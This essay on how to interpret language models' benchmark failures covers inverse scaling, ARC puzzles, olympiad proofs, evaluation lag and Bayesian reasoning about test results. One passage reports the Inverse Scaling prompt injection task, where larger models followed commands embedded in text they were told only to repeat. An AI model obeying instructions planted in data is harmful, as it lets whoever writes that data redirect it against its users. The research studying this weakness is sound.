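The best evidence for a lasting limit would be a score that falls as models grow. Researchers call this inverse scaling, and in 2022 a public contest called the Inverse Scaling Prize offered money for examples. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the 11 winners from 99 submissions. The organisers also tested entries on models that contestants could not use, to guard against tasks that exploited the quirks of one model family.

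Many of the winning tasks are easy for people. One asks a model to write a quotation that begins "Absence makes the heart grow" and ends in "heavy". Larger models preferred "fonder" more often than smaller ones did. Another task redefines π as 462 and asks for its first digit. A third inserts "not" into ordinary quiz questions, as in "A beagle is not a type of", with the choices "dog" and "pigeon".

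Paid workers agreed with the official answers on 98% to 100% of the items they checked. These figures are not a matched human baseline, because the workers were there to confirm the answers and could use the internet.

Wei, Kim and colleagues then ran the 11 tasks on Google's PaLM in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022). The largest version of PaLM had used about five times as much training compute as any model in the contest. Scores kept falling as the models grew on only four tasks. On six they fell and then rose, a pattern called U-shaped scaling, and on one they rose throughout.

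Wei and colleagues suggest that such tasks contain an easier distractor task, which a model learns to do first. The beagle question shows how this could work, with invented scores:

1. A small model can't handle the question format and guesses, so it scores 50%.
2. A medium-sized model knows that a beagle is a dog but overlooks "not". It scores 20%.
3. A large model notices "not" and scores 95%.

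The medium-sized model scored lower than the small one because it had learned something the small one lacked. A researcher who had only these two models would see the score fall with size and might predict that still larger models would do worse.

This explanation is still a hypothesis, and a U-shaped curve does not mean that models have solved the task. Wei and colleagues note that the largest PaLM often did no better than the smallest, and that even the best model was close to chance on the questions with "not". Some early scores were misleadingly high. In a logic task called Modus Tollens, every correct answer was "Yes", so a small model that always answered "Yes" would score 100% without reasoning logically. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge this imbalance and suggest that it explains why most models scored near 100% or 0%.

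Changing the prompt also changed how scores varied with model size. With one worked example in the prompt, PaLM's scores no longer fell across the full range of model sizes on any of the four tasks where they had still been falling. When the example included written reasoning, PaLM scored almost 100% on Modus Tollens at every size. The original decline therefore depended on both the model and the prompt, and using more inference compute removed it.

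In 2023, GPT-4 did well on Modus Tollens and on a task about judging bets, where three sizes of GPT-3 and then GPT-3.5 had done progressively worse. But it scored below chance, and below every GPT-3 model, on the altered quotations.

Performance can also improve with scale and then decline. In the contest's prompt injection task, the model had to repeat or capitalise sentences and ignore any commands inside them. Models improved as training increased to about 10²¹ arithmetic operations, then got worse because the larger ones began to follow the commands. McKenzie and colleagues thought this weakness was especially likely to persist because the usual training did not teach models to distinguish instructions from other text.

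More inference compute can also lower accuracy. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) presents tasks on which models do worse as they reason for longer. The researchers built the tasks to have this effect, and the earlier contest rewarded declines, so neither collection shows how common such declines are. But both show that a new task may not follow the upward trend seen on most tasks.

### Small models and the reasoning "mirage"

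Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) took another approach to studying what a type of model can do. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, they trained their own small models from scratch on an artificial task and compared many sizes.

They have good reasons for doing this. Outsiders don't know exactly what a commercial model was trained on, so they can't be sure that a "new" problem is new to it. Real tasks also mix many difficulties. In an artificial world, the researchers know every training example and can change one thing at a time.

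The task uses strings of letters and two operations. The first, here called "rotate", replaces each letter with the one 13 places along the alphabet, so APPL becomes NCCY. The second, "shift", moves the first letter to the end, so APPL becomes PPLA. Each problem applies two operations in a row. To rotate APPL and then shift it, the model writes the intermediate string NCCY as its reasoning and CCYN as its answer. The prompt refers to the operations only by labels that have no meaning outside the training examples.

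In one experiment, the models learned three of the four possible pairs: rotate–rotate, rotate–shift and shift–rotate. They were perfect on those pairs. On the missing pair, shift–shift, they always wrote the intermediate string correctly but gave the right final answer only 0.01% of the time. Similarly, models trained only on four-letter strings got every string of three or five letters wrong.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning is "a brittle mirage" outside the training distribution, the range of examples a model learned from. In an appendix they say it is "not a mechanism for genuine logical inference".

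The models seem to have failed on the missing pair because they had learned to rotate after every shift. In the training examples, every shift was followed by a rotation, so this rule fit the data perfectly, as did the correct rule of reading the second label. The few right answers also suggest that the models learned to rotate. Zhao and colleagues trace these answers to strings such as ANAN, for which shifting and rotating give the same result. Only 26 of the 456,976 possible four-letter strings have this property, or 0.006%, which rounds to the reported 0.01%.

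Most people would probably have guessed that the second label mattered, though Zhao and colleagues did not test anyone. The experiment is good evidence that learning to write out steps does not by itself lead a model to the rule its trainers intended. But the models quickly learned an unseen combination when the researchers added a small share of examples of it, about 0.015%, to the training data. Zhao and colleagues call such extra training a patch, not true generalisation, but it may equally have given the models the missing evidence that their shortcut was wrong.

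The study also includes a theorem that limits a model's expected error on a test. With *B* as the largest possible error on one problem and Δ as the difference between the training and test distributions, on a scale from 0 to 1, it states that

test error ≤ training error + 2*B*Δ + a term that shrinks as the training set grows

This is an upper bound, so a large Δ permits a large error but does not imply one. Because the missing pair never appears in training, Δ equals 1 and the bound is at least 2*B*, twice the largest possible error. The theorem therefore can't explain why the models failed on that pair, and any evidence for an explanation has to come from the experiments.

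Unlike many papers with a negative conclusion, this one reports a scaling trend. Its models ranged from 62,000 to 3 billion parameters, and all failed in much the same way. Larger models mastered the training material faster but did no better on material far from it. Zhao and colleagues also trained two existing models further on the artificial data, after which Llama 3 8B got 8.5% of unseen combinations right and Qwen3-14B got 0.01%.

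However, every model in the size comparison learned from the same narrow data. A model with 3 billion parameters that has only learned to rotate and shift letters differs from GPT-5 in more than size, because GPT-5 learned from a vast range of text and then practised solving problems. Zhao and colleagues attribute the failures to the distance between training and test, and wider training shortens that distance for many tasks. Their results support the claim that more parameters don't make up for narrow training, but they don't show how far a broadly trained model can go beyond its examples. Testing existing models on these puzzles, with the two operations explained in words, would come closer to showing that.

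### Olympiad proofs

Results on a hard test over time show how long a conclusion drawn at one moment holds. Reasoning models had done well in mathematics competitions that mark only the final answer. In March 2025, *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck et al., 2025) tested whether they could write full proofs, using the six problems from that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad, one of the hardest contests for American high-school students. The problems had only just appeared, so the models could not have memorised them.

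In the first version of the study, the models averaged under 5%. A revision added Google's newly released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored about 25%. The study concluded that there were "substantial limitations of current LLMs in generating rigorous proofs". The results supported this conclusion well, and the word "current" limited it to the models available at the time.

Four months later, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. These problems were also new and required proofs. The later results show that the failures in March 2025 did not reflect a limit on language models in general. The two sets of results are not a controlled comparison, because the contests, markers and models all differed, and the companies probably allowed far more inference compute.

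Asking for a proof was a reasonable way to make the test harder. A model can reach a correct number by guesswork or faulty reasoning, and a marker who sees only the number will miss this. The proof test therefore measured rigorous reasoning more directly than the answer-only contests did, and its low scores revealed a real weakness in the models of that time.

### The ARC puzzles

François Chollet introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus in 2019 to test how well a solver handles problems it has not seen. As *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) explains, each puzzle in the original set, now called ARC-AGI-1, shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which an unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver must apply the rule to a new grid. The puzzles rely only on basic ideas such as counting, simple geometry and the persistence of objects.

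For years, larger language models made little progress on the puzzles. GPT-3 solved none in 2020, and GPT-4o solved about 5% in 2024. Then, in December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with far more inference compute. The earlier trend would not have predicted this, because the improvement didn't come from making models larger.

ARC-AGI-2, a harder set in the same format, followed in 2025. Its makers tested the puzzles on more than 400 people and kept only the ones that at least two people had solved within two attempts. The human score of 100% therefore means that every puzzle can be solved by some people. The average participant solved only about 60% of the puzzles they tried, which is closer to what a typical person would score. The reasoning models of early 2025 scored in the low single digits.

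By February 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached 77% on ARC-AGI-2, above the average participant. Yet *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey from the following month, still puts language models below 20% in one passage. It uses this outdated score to support a general claim that broad knowledge and the ability to solve new problems are independent challenges.

The third version, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026 and replaced the grids with small interactive environments. The solver gets no instructions and has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report from the foundation that runs the series, says every version is meant to be "easy for humans, hard for AI". That is a sensible way to find out what models still lack, but it also means a low score at launch is partly a result of the design. A new version follows when models catch up with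 the old one, so there will usually be an ARC test on which they look far behind people.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Harness | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring (launch) | Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | 0.5% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | Standard | 30.2% |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

The first score comes from *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the test. It reports that people can solve every environment, but as with the grids, this doesn't necessarily mean that one typical person could solve them all. The score also depends on how efficiently a system acts compared with people, so a model can lose points by reaching the goal slowly. The later scores come from two ARC Prize Foundation pages, *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026). The Claude Opus 5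 page also gives that model's score on ARC-AGI-1 as 97.5%. A critic could therefore have described the same model as nearly perfect by citing ARC-AGI-1, or as failing more than two-thirds of the test by citing ARC-AGI-3.

The last two rows describe one model on one day. The foundation compares models using the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models. The Provider Adapter harness adds features OpenAI designed to manage the model's context during a long task. Switching to it raised the score by 37 points, more than the 33-point gap between Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra on the Standard harness.

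The right score depends on the target ability. If keeping track of a long game is an auxiliary demand, the added features only remove an obstacle. But *ARC Prize 2025* lists memory, exploration and planning among the abilities that the new version is meant to require. By that definition, the second harness supplies part of the ability that the test was designed to measure. The higher score may still be the better guide for a customer who will use the model with OpenAI's own software.

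### What a later success leaves standing

Defenders of hard variants can reasonably reply to this record that a rising score may show that models have practised one kind of puzzle, while the general ability it was meant to test has hardly changed. Once researchers publish a variant, its problems and solutions can enter the training data of later models. Developers can also train on thousands of similar problems that they generate themselves. *ARC-AGI-3* warns that even carefully built sets of fixed puzzles can lose their value in this way.

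How much this matters depends on the original claim. If a paper said that language models can't solve a certain kind of puzzle, a model that learned to solve new examples through practice refutes it, just as a pupil who has practised long division can divide. But success after heavy practice on one kind of puzzle is only weak evidence against the claim that models can't cope with unfamiliar problems. New problems help to rule out memorisation. Nobody had published the 2025 contest problems beforehand, so memorised solutions can't explain the gold-medal results, though the models had certainly practised on earlier problems.

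A later success also doesn't make an earlier measurement false. The models of March 2025 did write poor proofs, and a teacher who used one to mark homework that spring would have got poor results. The later success can refute a prediction, or a claim about every model of that kind.

Some weaknesses have persisted through several generations of models. GPT-4 had trouble counting items in a list, and GPT-5.2 showed a similar weakness in 2026 when it miscopied rows of checkers. The model that Debnath and colleagues tested that year still did much worse on renamed planning problems than on the originals, though Gemini 3.1 Pro had nearly overcome this difficulty.

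A claim that a weakness is permanent needs the same kind of evidence as a claim that it is fading. A failure by one current model is a single data point, just as a failure by one older model was. The case for permanence is stronger if several generations of models have failed at about the same rate while improving on other tests, and if extra inference compute doesn't help.

### How old the tested models are

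Readers meet a result when it is published, by which time newer models are often available. Three studies from 2026 measure the delay.

Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, collected 11,628 medical papers and measured the time between the release of the newest model named in each paper and the paper's publication. The average rose from about four months in early 2023 to about 18 months in the second quarter of 2026. The median was three months for preprints and 21 months for randomised trials, which are the most trusted form of medical evidence.

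Bin Tareaf and colleagues found that trials were further behind than other papers because more of them tested discontinued model families. Of the trials that named a model, 62% had tested a discontinued family, compared with 16% of the preprints. Among studies of families still receiving new releases, trials were no further behind than other papers, though only 22 trials fell into this group. A slow trial is more likely to finish after its model has been discontinued, however, so this explanation is hard to separate completely from the slow pace of trials.

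Age is an imperfect measure, because a company may release a strong model and a weak one on the same day. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, instead used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. They identified 18,574 papers that evaluate language models in medicine, law, coding, education, science and other fields. Where they could score the models, they compared the strongest one in each paper with the strongest one available at the time of testing. The median gap was 10.45 points, which is larger than the 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, a later model from a higher tier. The gap grew by about four points a year. In the first quarter of 2026, the strongest model in a paper was most often GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released in May 2024.

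The size of the gap is uncertain. Most papers do not give a test date, so Gringras and Salahshoor usually assumed one 180 days before publication. In the 746 papers that gave a date and could be scored, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Those papers may be more carefully done than the rest, but the smaller gap is a reason to trust the direction of the finding more than its size.

Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts state conclusions about AI in general rather than about the models tested. This affects positive conclusions as much as negative ones. They had expected papers with negative conclusions to use weaker models, relative to the best available, but found no such difference. Outdated models are therefore a problem across the literature. The audit did not rerun the tests, so it does not show that any particular failure would disappear with a newer model.

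*The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026), a smaller audit of 40 publications, found that the newest model a publication named was typically about nine months old when the publication appeared. It cautions against treating age as a measure of error. A 500-day-old study may still be the best account of the setting it examined, and a benchmark result can mislead after only 20 days if it leaves out the harness or draws a conclusion about "AI". The audit recommends separating historical measurements from claims about the present, and updating only the claims that depend on the newest models.

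Many papers leave out the details a reader needs to do this. Of those whose full text Gringras and Salahshoor could analyse, 18.4% gave the date of the test. Of the papers on models that can reason at length, 21.2% reported whether reasoning was switched on.

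## From the result to "cannot reason"

Maya's teacher could have written any of five things in her school report: that she got ten of these twenty problems wrong, that she does badly when he dictates prices, that she is unreliable at multiplication, that she can't multiply, or that no nine-year-old can. Each statement claims more than the one before it. His test establishes only the first and gives some support to the second.

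### Five claims a failure might support

Researchers who report a model's failure can choose from the same range of claims. The table illustrates them with shift ciphers, which encode a message by moving every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of one, "cat" becomes "dbu".

| Claim | Example | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The model failed these items | GPT-4 got these ten messages wrong | The model's answers, and a check that each problem has a correct solution |
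| It fails under these conditions | GPT-4 usually gets a shift of 12 wrong when it must answer at once | Enough items to estimate a failure rate, with the prompt and settings reported |
| It is unreliable at the task | Users can't rely on GPT-4 to decode shift ciphers | Failure rates on the items and prompts users would try, and the error rate they can accept |
| It lacks the ability | GPT-4 has no way to decode an unfamiliar shift | Failure with the best available prompts and the fewest auxiliary demands, and an explanation of any successes |
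| No model of this kind can have it | No language model can decode an unfamiliar shift | A proof that applies to real models, or failure that persists across sizes, generations and training methods |

Showing that a model lacks an ability is much harder than showing that it is unreliable, because the stronger claim is true only if the model fails under every prompt, including those nobody has tried. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) make this point about their own experiments in *Embers of autoregression*, which gave models plain requests without asking for written steps. They say this would be a poor method for showing that models can't do something, and their own claims have the form "X is harder than Y".

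GPT-4 decoded at least half of the messages with a shift of 1, 3 or 13, the three most common shifts in a large collection of web text. With any other shift it decoded fewer than 3%. This is good evidence that GPT-4 was unreliable at the task. But written steps raised its accuracy substantially, so the low scores with plain requests don't show that it lacked the ability. Claude 3 did well on some of the rare shifts, which is evidence against any claim about language models in general.

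The claim that a model "cannot reason" goes even further, because it extends a result on one task to a whole family of tasks. A model that failed every cipher under every prompt might still be able to plan a journey or find the flaw in an argument.

### How much a failure should change a belief

Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that a model has an ability and that it lacks it. A model without the ability would fail a certain test 95% of the time. The model fails. How far this should move the reader depends on how often a model that does have the ability would also fail. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence,

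P(ability absent, given the failure) = 0.95 / (0.95 + P(failure if able))

The table compares a test that an able model usually fails with one that it usually passes. All the numbers are illustrative.

| | Very hard variant | Test with few extra demands |
|---|---|---|
| How often an able model fails | 80% | 10% |
| Belief that the ability is absent, after a failure | 54% | 90% |
| Belief that the ability is present, after a success | 80% | 95% |

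If a reader starts out undecided, the model's failure on the hard variant raises their confidence that it lacks the ability only from 50% to 54%. A pass would have raised their confidence that it has the ability to 80%. A very hard variant is therefore a reasonable way to confirm an ability but a poor way to rule one out.

Repeating the test adds little evidence if the failures share a cause. Ten independent failures on the hard variant would make it 85% likely that the model lacks the ability. But if the model failed all ten because the answers were longer than its output limit, the ten failures provide little more evidence than one.

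The conclusion also depends on what the reader believed before the test. If the model's record on other tests had already lowered the probability that it lacks the ability to 20%, failing the hard variant would raise that probability only to 23%, while failing the test with few extra demands would raise it to 70%.

The inference from a low score to "cannot reason" depends on how often a model that can reason would still fail the test. A paper that reports only a score gives readers no way to estimate this rate. Human scores, low-demand tests of the same ability and separate measurements of the auxiliary demands all help to estimate it.

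### When a counterexample is enough

A failure can refute a claim of success if the claim covers the case that failed. If a company says its program multiplies any two three-digit numbers correctly, one wrong product refutes the claim. If the company says the program is right 99% of the time, one mistake would not refute that, but ten mistakes in a hundred randomly chosen problems would.

A claim of general ability is vulnerable in the same way. Someone who decodes a shift of 13 by moving each letter back 13 places can decode a shift of 12 just as well. GPT-4 could not do so when it had to answer immediately, so under those conditions it was not using a method that works for every shift. Its wrong answers also suggest this. Given one message with a shift of 10, it replied with the opening of Hamlet's "To be, or not to be" speech.

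Lewis and Mitchell rely on this logic in their study of analogies. They argue that if a system uses robust abstract reasoning, its performance should not decline substantially on variants that test the same reasoning. The argument is valid if the variant adds no other demands, which is disputable for the shuffled alphabets. It is safer to apply the argument to another of their tests, in which the solver chose between answers to an analogy about short stories. The order of the answers affected the GPT models' performance but not people's. Reordering the answers adds no work for the solver, so this result is a clean counterexample to the claim that these models were robust.

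Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models often lack the robustness of human analogy-making. The press releases had broader titles. The University of Amsterdam's was *Why GPT can't think like humans* (2025), which could mean merely that GPT models reason differently, though many readers will take it to mean that they can't reason. The Santa Fe Institute's was *Study: Large language models still lack general reasoning skills*. The study covered analogies, and the newest model it tested was GPT-4. OpenAI had released its reasoning model o1 several months before the press releases appeared.

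Robustness is worth testing regardless of those titles. Lewis points out in the Santa Fe Institute release that models will regularly be used in situations unlike their training data. A user who words a question in a new way needs to know whether the answer will still be right, and can't learn that from a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions.

### Predicting failures from how a model learns

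McCoy and colleagues may have made the best use of failures, because they predicted where models would fail before testing them. Language models learn by predicting the next word in internet text, so the researchers inferred that models would do better when the correct answer is a likely piece of text, even on tasks where likelihood should make no difference.

A shift cipher has only one correct answer. But a model's reading of the coded letters is slightly uncertain, and it also has expectations about what people usually write. The two combine as

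P(answer, given the code) ∝ P(code, given the answer) × P(answer)

In one test message, the correct decoding was that some names "were chanted for security reasons", but GPT-4 wrote "changed" instead of "chanted". Suppose, with invented numbers, that the coded letters favoured "chanted" by 9 to 1 but ordinary English favoured "changed" by 20 to 1. Together they favour "changed" by 20 to 9, so the model would give the wrong word even though it had read the letters fairly well.

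The results matched the prediction. With a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages that were ordinary sentences and 13% of those that were improbable word sequences. When it had to reverse a list of words, it scored 97% if the answer was a likely sentence and 53% if it was not.

McCoy and colleagues also predicted that models would do worse on rare tasks than on common ones of the same complexity. GPT-4 did well at multiplying a number by 9/5 and adding 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. It did poorly at multiplying by 7/5 and adding 31, which has no special use. The two calculations need almost the same steps, and GPT-4 received them in the same way, so auxiliary demands are a poor explanation for the difference.

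Neither comparison shows that the models were unlike people. McCoy and colleagues say they can't make strong claims about how the two differ without testing people in the same settings. They expect people to be less sensitive than the models to how common a task is, though people also do better on tasks they have practised.

In a follow-up, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested a September 2024 preview of o1 and found that much of the difficulty had gone. All five earlier models had been much worse at forming a word from the second letters of a list of words than from the first letters. The o1 preview scored 99.9% on the second letters and 100% on the first.

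Scores that close to 100% could hide a remaining difference, so McCoy and colleagues made some of the tests harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 sorted the list into alphabetical order substantially better than into reverse order. It also used far more tokens on the second-letter task than on the first-letter one, though its scores on the two were nearly equal. On ciphers with a shift of 13, its accuracy still ranged from 47% on the least likely messages to 92% on the most likely.

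A harder variant was the right tool here because the researchers used it to compare two conditions and did not treat a low score as proof that an ability was missing. A 2023 paper claiming that language models can't form words from second letters would have been wrong within about a year. The claim that the rarer task is harder for them still held, at least when difficulty is measured by the number of tokens.

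### Marcus on reliability

Critics of the Apple study often pointed out that many people also fail the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, written soon after the preprint appeared, Marcus calls this a weakness in the paper's argument but denies that it excuses the models. He says people invented calculators and computers because humans make mistakes in long, tedious work. He argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) should combine human adaptability with the reliability of a computer, so failing to carry the one still counts against a machine even though people do it too.

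He adds that people often fail for lack of memory, whereas a model has gigabytes of it. Those gigabytes mostly store what the model learned in training, not the positions of disks. The text that a model can write and reread is closer to a person's notepad. But the eight-disk solution took up only a small part of the available space, so lack of room doesn't explain the models' failure here either.

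Marcus also warns that a user who sees a model solve the puzzle with four disks may mistakenly assume that it has a general solution and rely on it for more disks. This is a serious concern for anyone choosing software, however reasoning is defined. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made errors with seven or eight disks, which a conventional program handles without error.

These arguments support the claim that the tested models were unreliable at long exact procedures. Marcus also says that the chances of "models like Claude or o3" reaching AGI "seem truly remote". Whether he is right depends on what later models can do, and on whether a model that writes and runs a program counts as the same system. He acknowledges that models can sometimes make up for their weaknesses by writing code, but says that even this is unreliable. The Apple study can't show whether it is, because it didn't let the models use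 tools.

### Arguments for a permanent limit

Claims that neural networks have a fundamental limitation go back to the 1960s, and many follow the same pattern. The critic concedes that the networks do impressive things in practice, shows that they fail in a simple setting, either in theory or by experiment, and concludes that the impressive results are an illusion produced by memorised examples or shortcuts. The Apple study followed this pattern when it inferred "fundamental barriers" from results on four puzzles.

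In an early example, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that a single-layer network can't compute "exclusive or", a function of two inputs that equals 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Such a network multiplies the first input by a weight *w*₁ and the second by a weight *w*₂, and outputs 1 if the sum is greater than a threshold *t*.

1. When both inputs are 0, the total is 0 and the output must be 0. So *t* can't be negative.
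2. When only one input is 1, the output must be 1. So *w*₁ and *w*₂ must each be greater than *t*.
3. When both inputs are 1, the total is *w*₁ + *w*₂, which is greater than 2*t* and therefore greater than *t*. The network outputs 1, but the correct output is 0.

This proof holds however much a network is trained, and it helped bring on a long slump in AI research. But it applies only to networks with one layer. Adding a second layer removes the limit, and current models have many layers.

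Concluding from experiments on toy problems that a model's success was an illusion also assumes that the model either follows a fully general method or merely recites. Most solvers do some of both. When Maya works out 14 × 6 on paper, she recalls that 4 × 6 is 24 and then follows a procedure for carrying the 2. Finding a problem she can't solve would not show that the rest of her arithmetic was fake.

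A good argument for a permanent limit would need a proof or a persistent failure. It would also need to explain how the models can already do practical work, such as writing software, and why researchers who try to remove the limit will keep failing.

### How failures outgrow their evidence

Other researchers can also overstate a result when they cite it. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman, 2022) collects cases from language-processing research. In 2017, Jia and Liang automatically altered passages in a reading test so that many leading systems gave wrong answers, while people were not fooled. The best system in their study scored 81 out of 100 on the original test and 39 on the harder of two altered versions. By 2019 a newer model, XLNet, scored 89 and 69. Yet Bowman found later papers citing the 2017 result as evidence about current systems. One was an award-winning paper from 2020,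 when the best models made about half as many errors on the altered passages as the best system in the 2017 study.

Later papers can overstate philosophical arguments in the same way. In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on the form of language can't in principle learn meaning. Bowman accepts this if "meaning" refers to the relation between words and a world outside language. By that definition, a translation program trained only on text handles no meaning, however well it translates and however rich its internal model of the world. The argument is therefore no basis for predicting how well such a program will do on text-only tasks. But some papers cited it as if it had shown that particular models performed well by exploiting biased patterns in their data.

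Low scores on adversarially selected tests can also mislead when papers cite them without mentioning how the items were chosen. One paper Bowman gives as an example used such scores to say that language models ignore negation.

The pattern also appears in more recent writing. Mitchell's 2026 essay in The Yale Review, *Jagged Intelligence*, illustrates the weaknesses of "today's AI systems" with Apple's problem about small kiwis, but the models in that study dated from 2024 or earlier. Her point may well hold for newer models, since a retest in March 2026 found a similar drop in accuracy, though much of that drop came from statements that another model classified as ambiguous.

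Bowman sees underclaiming largely as a well-meant reaction to hype. One reply is that ordinary academic incentives explain his cases better. Researchers who present a new method gain if existing methods look bad, and they need a problem for the new method to solve. Others copy a standard citation without checking what it showed. Researchers who report that existing systems fail at something and then offer a system that succeeds are hardly trying to deflate hype. Bowman largely accepted this reply, saying he had chosen a charitable account partly to keep the trust of the researchers he was criticising. He also noted that the incentives explanation fits less well for papers that only analyse existing models. The two accounts are compatible, and both are guesses about motives.

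Whatever the cause, he proposes that anyone who describes a model's failure should state what kind of model failed, whether it was significantly less capable than the best available, and whether the test was set up to trick that model or one like it. He asks for this only with failures, because developers are likely to repeat a success on each new generation of models but have little reason to repeat a failure.

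### The same mistake in reverse

People also infer too much from success. Suppose a model with some ability would pass a benchmark 95% of the time, and a model without it would pass 80% of the time because it had seen similar questions in training. If we start from even odds, a pass raises the probability that the model has the ability to only 54%. Failure on the very hard variant raised the probability that the model lacks the ability by just as little.

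In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, based on a talk at NeurIPS 2025, Mitchell describes Clever Hans, a German horse that answered arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. A panel examined him in 1904 and concluded that his abilities were genuine. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst later found that Hans could not answer if the questioner didn't know the answer, or if Hans couldn't see the questioner's face. Hans had been watching the questioner for unintended signs that it was time to stop tapping.

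Pfungst was right to conclude from Clever Hans's failure on a variant of the test that the horse couldn't do arithmetic. Hiding the questioner's face didn't make the sums any harder, so a horse that could do arithmetic should still have passed. It only removed the cues that a horse that couldn't do arithmetic would have needed.

Models can also be right for the wrong reasons. A network that classified photographs of skin lesions was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the picture contained a ruler, because doctors had often photographed malignant lesions beside one. Mitchell also reports in *Jagged Intelligence* that GPT-4 did exceptionally well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones, which strongly suggests that it had seen the earlier problems.

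Her group gave OpenAI's o3 and two other reasoning models a simpler version of the ARC grid puzzles and asked them to state the rule they had used. When the models produced the right grid, they stated the intended rule about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. The remaining rules were either wrong or fitted the examples without capturing the intended idea. This suggests that scoring only the grids overstated how well the models understood the puzzles. The evidence is not conclusive, because a stated rule may not describe how the solver reached the answer.

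Both kinds of mistake are easier to make with models than with people. A person who passes a difficult mathematics exam can almost certainly do simple sums, and one who can't do simple sums will almost certainly fail the exam. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that AI breaks such patterns by combining superhuman performance in some areas with errors that few people would make. It defines general intelligence as the ability to achieve a broad range of goals in a broad range of environments, and denies that a single number can capture this ability. On that view, a model's success on an exam or failure on an easy puzzle is weaker evidence about its other abilities than the same result would be for a person.

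### What each mistake costs when a company releases a model

Suppose a company wants to know whether an unreleased model could help an amateur break into computer networks. If its evaluators wrongly conclude that the model can't, the company may release it without safeguards and leave attackers to discover what it can do. If the evaluators wrongly conclude that it can, the company needlessly delays the release and turns away legitimate users, such as professional security testers.

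The two mistakes rarely do equal harm. If missing a real danger would do 20 times as much harm as adding unnecessary safeguards, the safeguards are worth having whenever the chance that the model has the ability is above 1 in 21, or about 5%. That chance is still 46% after a failure on the very hard variant described earlier, and 10% after a failure on the test with few extra demands, so neither result would justify leaving the safeguards out. To justify that from even odds, the evaluators would need a test that an able model fails less than 5% of the time, which means giving the model good prompts, suitable tools and enough room to work.

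Bowman also describes a slower harm, which is that researchers lose credibility. Some may stress a model's limitations to discourage harmful uses. But an employer who uses a model to screen job applications, and sees that it works, has little reason to believe researchers who say it doesn't understand language. The employer may then ignore the same researchers when they warn, correctly, that the model is biased against some applicants. Bowman adds that governments and companies can't prepare for more capable systems if researchers understate what present ones can do. He warns just as clearly that overclaiming encourages reckless use where mistakes do serious harm.

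That danger matters most if the company also plans to sell the model as a bookkeeper. Wrongly claiming that the model can keep accounts reliably leaves customers with false accounts, possibly for months before anyone notices, which is worse than losing some sales by wrongly denying that it can keep accounts. To decide whether to sell it, the company needs evidence of failures on long tasks and on records full of irrelevant detail, even if the model understands bookkeeping well.

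## Designing a test that separates the explanations

Suppose the company that hoped to sell its model as a bookkeeper also wants to sell it as an assistant that schedules meetings. Its customers have unusual calendar rules, so an evaluator has to find out whether the model can schedule meetings under rules that are probably new to it. Her test and its results are invented for this example.

### A claim that the results could refute

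She first defines the target ability. The model gets a list of meetings, the people who must attend each one, the hours when somebody is away, and the office's rules. It must produce a timetable that breaks none of the rules. The ability does not include writing polite invitations or choosing the most convenient of several valid timetables.

Many benchmark papers define the ability they test loosely. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences for construct validity, which is how well a test measures what its makers say it does. They found that 78.2% of the papers defined the target ability, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. These percentages are approximate because pairs of reviewers who coded the same 46 papers agreed only moderately.

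Next the evaluator writes down her claim: "This model can't schedule meetings under an unfamiliar rule, although it can under an ordinary one." Before running the test, she decides what result would make her give it up. Guessing will almost never produce a valid timetable, so she will drop "can't" if the model solves more than one in ten short problems under the unfamiliar rule. To make the weaker claim that the model is less reliable under the unfamiliar rule, she would need its score to be at least ten points lower than under the ordinary rule on problems of the same length.

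### Two rules and two lengths

In every problem, nobody can be in two meetings at once. The ordinary rule adds that a briefing comes before the meeting it belongs to. Under the unfamiliar rule, the briefing comes after the meeting. A small example has three one-hour slots, at 9, 10 and 11, and three meetings:

- the budget meeting, for Ana and Ben,
- the budget briefing, for Ana and Cara,
- the hiring meeting, for Ben and Cara.

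Any two of these meetings share a person, so all three need different hours. Ben is away at 10, so his two meetings must take 9 and 11, which leaves 10 for the briefing. Under the ordinary rule, the budget meeting has to follow the briefing, so it goes at 11 and hiring goes at 9. Under the unfamiliar rule, the budget meeting goes at 9 and hiring at 11. Each version has exactly one solution, and the two solutions put the meetings in opposite orders.

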